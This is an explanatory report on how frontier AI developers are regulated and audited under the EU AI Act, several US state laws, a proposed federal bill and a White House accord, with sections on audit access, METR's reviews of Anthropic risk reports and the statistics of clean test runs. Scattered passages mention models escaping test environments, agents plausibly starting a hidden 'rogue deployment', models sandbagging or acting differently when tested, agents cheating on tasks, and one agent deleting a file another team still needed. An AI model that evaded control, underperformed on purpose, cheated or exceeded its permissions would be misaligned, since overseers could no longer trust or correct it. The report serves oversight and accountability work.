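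The company then takes precautions and tests the software. It might decide in advance that the software must select women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. If the first test gives 82%, it might remove the data on career gaps, retrain the model and reach 93%. The file includes both results, the change and the reasons for accepting the remaining difference. Neither the Act nor EN 18286 sets a threshold, so the 90% is the company's own choice, and an authority that thought it too low would have to argue from the Act's general wording.

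Testing for other kinds of bias may require data that companies are normally not allowed to use, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Omnibus keeps an exception that lets a company process such data if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them after correcting the bias.

The company adds the risk file to the technical documentation, which also covers the model, training data, test results, logging and arrangements for human oversight. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The company also writes instructions for employers, stating how accurate the software is and how a recruiter can overrule it.

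Internal control consists of three checks, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces from the Act. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match the documentation. If the company has followed EN 18286, the first check should be fairly straightforward. The second is harder without the other standards, because the company has to decide for itself how much testing is enough and whether it has done that much.

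If the answer is yes, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the software meets the Act's requirements and makes the company responsible for that. It must keep the declaration for ten years, put the CE marking on the product or its documentation, and register the software in an EU database. It can then start selling. An outsider need not have read the risk file by this point, so the CE marking doesn't show that an inspector has approved the software.

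The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Scoring video interviews as well as written applications would almost certainly require a new assessment. If the software keeps learning after sale, the company can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in its original documentation. An authority would then check how broadly the company had described them, since "the model may improve over time" would cover almost any change.

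### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A developer can release a general-purpose model, such as one that writes, codes and answers questions on any subject, without a conformity assessment, a notified body or a CE marking for the model itself. The Act instead places duties on the developer, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

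A Code of Practice serves in place of harmonised standards. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code may use it to show that they comply. The Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve this kind of code by a formal legal act. Signatories benefit mainly because the AI Office knows what to check. Developers that do not sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties.

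The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control over the model and its use in large cyberattacks or in making chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the signatory assesses the model against the framework and sends the AI Office a report.

The chapter requires the developer to have independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and experience evaluating models, and they must protect confidential information. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must explain why it chose these evaluators and include any reports they have produced.

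The code allows two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and that nothing known about it suggests a greater risk. This exception saves effort on minor versions, but the developer makes the comparison itself. It is also of little use to a company releasing its most capable model yet, the case in which outside testing matters most.

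The second exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and cannot appoint any. The developer may then go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators with the right skills are scarce, so an exception like this was probably unavoidable. But it weakens the requirement, because a developer can make the job unattractive by offering little time or poor access, and then report that nobody suitable was available. The developer has to explain in its report why it appointed no one, and the AI Office can question that explanation.

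After release, signatories also have to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model for research on its risks, with an exception for similarly safe models. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The research could uncover problems that a few weeks of testing before release would miss.

All these outsiders evaluate the model, but the code does not require an independent audit of whether the developer followed its own framework, for instance whether managers delayed a release when the framework required it. The developer's own staff and the AI Office are responsible for checking this.

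The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Meta had refused in July, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluators, since the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them but does not require anyone independent to take part. A developer that does not sign the code can therefore propose to do all the testing itself, and the Commission has to decide whether that is adequate.

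## What must AI developers have audited under American law?

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety rules. It is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers. The EU's code of practice leaves this check to developers' own staff and the AI Office. A bill in Congress would also have outsiders judge whether the developers' rules are good enough.

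Compliance audits and adequacy assessments both start from the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, an outside party judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

### Keeping weak promises

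Suppose a developer's framework has a single test for biological weapons. Before each release, staff give the new model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology. If it gets more than 90% right, the company has to add filters that block dangerous answers. The latest model gets 84%, so the head of safety signs the release form and the company publishes the score.

A compliance auditor reads the test log, confirms that staff asked all 200 questions and tested the version customers received, checks the date of the signature, and passes the developer.

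Someone assessing adequacy would first examine the test questions. Multiple-choice questions mostly measure textbook knowledge, but an amateur trying to grow a virus probably needs more help working out why an experiment failed. The assessor would also find that the staff tested the model without web search, although customers have it, and that the developer set the limit at 90% because the previous model had scored 88% and nobody wanted to delay its release. The developer would fail this assessment even though it kept every promise it made.

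Conversely, a more careful company could fail its compliance audit even though its rules are much better than the first company's. It might promise to test whether its model helps novices in a real laboratory, then release the model three days before the results are in.

A law that requires only compliance audits therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are easy to keep and an auditor can't fault a company for breaking a promise it never made. Publishing the frameworks helps to some extent, since researchers and journalists can criticise a weak one, but a published framework need not include the test questions or the real reason for the 90%. These omissions weaken the argument for letting the public judge whether a framework is adequate and leaving auditors to check only whether staff follow it, which requires access to the company's records.

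Compliance is also easier to audit. Two competent auditors should agree on whether the staff ran a test, though they may well disagree on whether the test was good enough. A legislature that wants audits soon therefore has a good reason to start with compliance.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must publish a report that includes how far it involved outside evaluators. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and report serious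 safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither law requires an independent audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 cover the licensing and registration of auditors, not what developers must have audited.

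A large developer breaks California law if it departs from its own framework, but the state has no routine way of finding out. If the company in the example skipped its virology test for a minor update, an auditor would be more likely to notice than state officials, who would probably hear of it only from an employee, whom the law protects against retaliation, or after something had gone wrong.

Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement that AI developers use an auditor. The bill had broad support from both parties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, both in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

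Like California's law, it puts its main duties on large frontier developers. They must publish a framework, and update it every year, that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, their cybersecurity and internal governance, third-party evaluations, and the risks from models they use internally. The evaluations and the audit are separate duties, so a developer could hire one firm to attack its model and another to check whether the developer followed its framework.

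The law sets rules for the auditor's access, what the developer and auditor report, how long the developer keeps the results, and what it publishes. A state emergency management agency runs the incident reporting system in consultation with the Attorney General. The law also exempts some information from freedom of information requests, so a journalist may not be able to get from the state what a developer has left out of its public documents.

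LegiScan's summary of the law mentions no outside judgement of whether a framework is good enough. The company with the virology test would apparently pass in Illinois if it ran the test as promised. The law provides for interoperability with certain other regulatory regimes, which may reduce duplicate paperwork for companies that also report to California and New York.

### The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act

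The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require both compliance audits and adequacy assessments, but it has not become law. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Congress was at an impasse over AI at the end of September, and President Trump still opposed federal legislation. The bill is still worth studying because it specifies what an auditor would see and what an assessor of adequacy would have to decide.

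The federal bill sorts by size the companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. California's SB 53 measures size only by revenue, so most of it does not apply to a start-up that has raised billions but sells little. The federal bill would cover such a start-up as a large developer once its revenue passed $50 million.

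Every large developer would need a compliance audit each year. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer could restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read material on its premises. The auditor of the virology test, for example, might have to read the 200 questions in a locked room. That is sensible for questions about dangerous viruses, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding later.

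The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explains any material departures. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. This goes a little beyond checking records. For example, if the head of safety signs every release form but has no power to refuse, the auditor should report that.

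Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets, passages that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and information to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A compliance audit is largely about those mechanisms, so a developer could redact much of the report. It must describe and justify what it removes, and give the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system. The Attorney General, who would take a developer to court, gets the redacted copy.

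The bill addresses weak promises partly by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. Above that minimum, a developer could still loosen its rules if it published a justification within 30 days of a significant change. If the next model scored 93% on the virology test, the company could raise its limit to 95%, explain why, and pass its next audit.

### Adequacy in the FRONTIER Act

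Very large developers would need both the annual audit and continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess the framework, the company's governance, and how the company monitors and responds to risks. The assessment would cover models used internally as well as those on the market.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplement. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. Frequent reporting suits AI developers better than an annual audit, because a developer may release several models in a year.

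Under the bill, an assessor should judge precautions acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

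This gives more guidance on acceptable risk than the EU's AI Act does, but the test is odd because it compares total benefit with total risk. A developer can therefore pass even if it could easily have made its model safer. For example, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $1 billion would pass without a filter that costs $10 million and would halve those losses. The assessor would also have to estimate the benefits, which safety experts have no special training to do, and the developer has a strong incentive to forecast large ones.

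The bill sets a tight timetable for dealing with the findings. Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that the virology test is inadequate and recommends a harder one with web search switched on. The report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to get the findings softened before the government sees them. The company must reply in writing by 15 March, saying what it will do. If it offers harder questions but no web search, for example, the IVO then has a week to give its opinion on whether this is enough.

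By 31 March the company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The bill lets officials challenge excessive redactions here, though it has no such procedure for the annual audits. But the company doesn't have to publish the opinion, so the public would learn that the test was inadequate but not necessarily that the remedy was too.

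The bill itself also doesn't oblige the company to carry out the recommendation. It penalizes a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or not responding to a report, but not for ignoring the IVO's published advice. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model.

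### The White House Accord

With no federal law in place, the administration turned to a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the White House's later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although they signed the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign.

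The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends, in both training and use. These controls should also keep the model from hacking into systems, a clause that follows incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of their test environments. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

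It is unclear whether the outsider must do a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment, because a control may "work" by running as designed, as the virology test did, or by keeping the risk low. The company can also choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluator might test the model without looking at how managers decide to release it.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then report favourably on them. It could also accept a scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might mistake the result for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and an independent review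 of their work.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the gap is real. The U.S. House bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's findings. It also requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. A signatory of the accord could meet none of these requirements and still say it had hired an external auditor.

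The accord had no deadlines at first. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House announced several on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like watching the models than examining the company. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, so the auditors may start work a month before they have definite standards to audit against. By the same date each company will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

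Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent safety failures. Duball found that officials had announced no means of enforcing it. In Mascellino's account, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and none of the layers involves publishing them or sending them to the government. If an auditor found the virology test too weak, the board could decide to do nothing.

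Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law. For now, six companies have agreed to an outside check that neither California nor New York requires. Those covered by the Illinois law will soon need an auditor anyway, and could presumably use the same one for both.

The requirements compare as follows:

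| Measure | What an outsider must examine | Access | Frequency | Publication | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nothing; no independent audit required | No auditor's right of access | None | Developer publishes its framework and reports on new models | State law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance | Rules in the law | Every year | Rules in the law; some information exempt from freedom of information requests | State law, effective 1 January 2027 |
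| FRONTIER Act: audit of large developers | Whether the developer substantially complied with its framework | Records, staff and systems reasonably needed, under the developer's security rules | Every year | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act: assessment of very large developers | Whether framework, governance and precautions keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The same, but security rules must be narrow and the report must describe any material limits on access | At least every six months | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; officials can challenge redactions | Bill, not law |
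| White House Accord | Whether internal controls are working | Not specified | Not specified | Not required | Voluntary |

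## How is a frontier AI developer audited?

Illinois will soon require yearly audits, but auditors have no settled procedure for examining a frontier developer. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that the field had no detailed audit criteria that everyone accepted. The steps are familiar from other industries. The auditor and the developer agree on what to examine and arrange access. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff, tests models and safeguards, shares draft findings with the developer for comment, and issues an opinion. Later, someone checks whether the developer has fixed the problems.

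### Agreeing what to examine

Suppose the developer with the virology test asks an auditor to examine only its public chatbot. The auditor may find that staff kept every promise for the chatbot, but never hear about a stronger model that only the company's researchers use. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which people treat one part of a company as if it represented the whole. A test of the chatbot is also of little use once the company has added web search or relaxed a filter. A company may also guard its public service well but poorly protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

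They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers decide on releases. A narrower audit is still useful if the auditor states clearly what it left out.

The auditor also needs criteria. A frontier AI framework is usually too general to check as written, so someone has to turn its promises into questions with definite answers. For example, a developer may want its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) to stay accurate after release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) breaks this aim into five controls, such as naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor picks controls at random and checks whether the developer has carried them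 out.

The auditor can either grade each promise as it stands, which is cheaper but leaves more to interpretation, or score the company's processes on a five-level maturity scale.

Under the first method, the developer or a firm it hires writes the controls before the review. This gives the developer another chance to weaken its promises. For example, a control might require staff to meet after every release, which they can do without correcting anything in the safety case. The auditor should therefore first check whether the controls, taken together, would fulfil the promises.

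Some commitments are impossible to check. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 document in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which Anthropic would satisfy whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues want developers to state when they will consult experts, and reviewers to list any commitments that need more detail.

### What an auditor can see

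An auditor's access to a model ranges from "black-box", which means sending it prompts and reading the answers, to "white-box", which means full access to its weights and internal calculations. "Grey-box" access is in between. For example, the auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word. An auditor can have extensive access to the model but little access to company records and staff, or the reverse.

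| Access | What it helps an auditor find out | What commonly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model gives dangerous help in standard tests | Short testing periods, caps on the number of queries, and no view of why the model answers as it does |
| Model internals | Whether stronger methods, such as retraining the model, bring out abilities that prompts miss | Fear of theft, and auditors' lack of specialist skills and computing power |
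| Company records and staff | Whether the company did what it promised, and who made the decisions | Confidentiality, the company's choice of what to show, and staff who hold back |

Even when auditors can only query a model, their results depend on which version they query. A chatbot that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology test even if it could otherwise answer the questions. An auditor who wants to know what a criminal could get out of the model after bypassing its safeguards needs a version without those safeguards.

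In 2024 Stephen Casper and others argued that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises their reasons. Auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the results. They may also misunderstand what caused an answer if they don't know how the developer designed the model.

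Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside assessors still mostly queried models, and rarely if ever saw their internals or even basic documents about their training. Outsiders also cannot always be sure which model they are testing. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, professional testers of that Anthropic model couldn't readily tell whether the full model or a lesser one was answering under the same name.

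The largest step so far came in February and March 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used them. An auditor with access only to public products could not have tested those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge.

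The companies took part in this pilot by choice. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to give evaluators "sufficient access", including to model internals where appropriate, but Hurel and colleagues note that people disagree about what is sufficient. In May 2026 they found no shared international standard.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Outsiders with legitimate access have caused serious leaks before. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the cloud storage of Capital One, a bank. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing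 network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies. The report rates how much each type of access adds to risks such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Queries and evaluation results are the least dangerous, although a competitor can train a copy on a large number of answers. The ratings are rough, since companies have disclosed few incidents and some threats are hypothetical.

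The report then matches each risk with precautions. To prevent theft, for example, the developer can keep the weights in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where evaluators can run tests but cannot copy the model. The developer can also restrict an evaluator's account to the agreed task and make the password expire automatically. The two sides also agree on screening the evaluators, reporting any breach and destroying data afterwards.

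Some of these precautions could weaken an audit. The taskforce wants the developer to review patterns in the evaluators' queries, which would help it notice someone trying to copy the model. But a developer that can read the auditor's questions can also train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testing environments that the developer cannot observe, and a commitment from developers not to train on the auditor's questions without consent. Software from OpenMined can protect both sides, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use, so for now auditors of large models have to rely mostly on the contract.

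The taskforce did not cover board minutes or staff interviews. For these, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use. The auditor can read documents on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop. Another method is the "clean team" used in mergers, whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it.

### Records, interviews and tests

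Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four groups, each more revealing and generally more confidential than the last. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows whether it has put its rules into practice. Operational evidence comes from interviews, staff messages and observation of staff at work. Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the model itself.

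In the virology case, the organisation chart might show that the head of safety can stop a release. An approval email would show that she signed the form. It might take an interview or a message to reveal that she received the test results an hour before launch, after the marketing campaign had begun.

Staff may not tell the auditor such things. They may fear retaliation, think that nothing will change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Many also gain financially if the release goes ahead. The company's lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a record that staff knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They also warn that staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

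The company can also withhold information. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing their own random samples of logs and comparing internal documents with public ones. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The auditor then tests the model and the safeguards. For the virology test, the auditor might rerun a sample of the 200 questions to see whether the published 84% can be reproduced, add new questions the developer has never seen, and try to get past the filters. The auditor should also check that customers get the version of the model that was tested, with the same settings. The auditor can test a control by staging an incident and timing the staff's response.

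Evaluators often have only a few weeks, and sometimes days, to test a model, and they have far less computing power than the developer. Slow models time out, and the developer may update the model halfway through, which makes the earlier results useless. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, or deliberately do badly. An evaluation that doesn't find a dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

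### From draft findings to follow-up

Before finishing, the auditor shows the developer the draft findings so the developer can correct mistakes and supply missing evidence. This step is necessary because an outsider will misunderstand some things about a complicated company, but it also gives the developer a chance to press the auditor to soften the findings. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record the developer's objections, and an arbitrator to settle disputes the two sides cannot resolve.

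The final report should state the audit's scope, the conclusions and the reasons for them, how confident the auditor is, and what the developer should fix. The board gets the full text, and the public may get a summary, which the auditor should confirm is fair.

A developer that commissions a voluntary review can choose to publish much less. In the least thorough version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees only structural evidence and grades the promises as written, and the company announces that a review took place. The company could truthfully advertise an independent review even if the reviewer had read little more than its organisation chart and board minutes. In their most thorough version, the reviewer uses all four kinds of evidence and the company publishes a summary report. If the reviewer finds violations in key areas, the company also delays certain steps in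 developing or releasing models until it has corrected the violations.

Because findings go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors re-examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the model's behaviour and settings continuously. An audit opinion would lapse if the facts behind it changed, but there is no agreement on how much a model must change before this happens.

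### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published that spring, shows most of the steps in practice. It covers the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model of its own, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

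Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement, which included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up its research. METR also used material from an earlier review and its own tests of the model. It judged whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported each claim, and whether the claim was right.

The argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they might have meant 1% or 49%.

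Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no. A reader of the public report could not have known this. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not address the possibility that AI might speed up research dangerously while people still chose its overall direction.

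METR decided that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but that its conclusion was correct. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. This is a sensible way to judge a model that is already on sale, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no record of public use. METR likewise wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same model, that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

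The work took about seven weeks. Anthropic shared the supplement on 6 March, and METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April, METR delivered two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections, including to the survey result. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first and promised another review if the actual corrections differed materially from those it had assumed.

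Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the text. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

METR examined Anthropic's argument but did not audit whether Anthropic's staff had followed the company's framework. The review also did not become routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, may request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

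### Four levels of assurance

Saying that a developer "passed an audit" can mean that the auditor spent three weeks sending prompts or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. A level measures how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

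| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor still cannot rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, including with some safeguards off; a few internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; models the company has not disclosed | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
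| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and counted METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest examples. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, although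 a treaty between the United States and China might one day require AAL-4.

METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 do not seem to reach AAL-2, since the evidence they list includes neither interviews across departments nor samples of system logs. METR's assessment of four companies is harder to place because it involved more access to internal models than a typical AAL-1 audit but covered only one month. Each higher level combines more time with more access, so an auditor who has one without the other should report each separately.

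The FRONTIER Act would probably give auditors enough access for an AAL-2 audit, and the cost should not be much of an obstacle for developers the bill classes as "very large".

At AAL-2, the auditor of the virology test could rerun the questions, read the messages about the release and interview the head of safety. That should expose careless work or cherry-picked results. But at both recommended levels, the auditor assumes the developer is not actively lying. If the developer had secretly trained a second, more dangerous model, an AAL-2 auditor would probably not find it.

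## What does a clean audit report prove?

Suppose an auditor tests an AI agent that does office work, such as filing documents and clearing out shared folders. A run counts as a failure if the agent deletes something without permission. The auditor completes 3,000 runs without a failure and reports this. The agent may still fail in everyday use, and a short calculation gives an idea of how often.

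### The rule of three

If the agent fails at a share p of its tasks, its chance of completing one task without failing is 1 − p, and its chance of completing n independent tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this second chance falls to 5%, below which a clean result is by convention considered implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but n clean tests cannot show that.

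| Clean independent runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An auditor could run three million quick automated tests, but not three million tests in which an agent works for hours or an expert reads each result. So whether 3,000 runs are enough depends on how severe the harm is. Backups can repair most of the damage if an agent wrongly deletes a thousand files a day, but it would be a catastrophe if a thousand people a day got real help with a biological weapon. For harms that severe, an auditor also needs other evidence, such as evidence that a second safeguard would catch what the first one missed.

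The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the software that reviews the runs catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests, treats its own figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some cases.

The runs must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 100 tasks and ran each one 30 times, and the result depends almost entirely on the task, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs would. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

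The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

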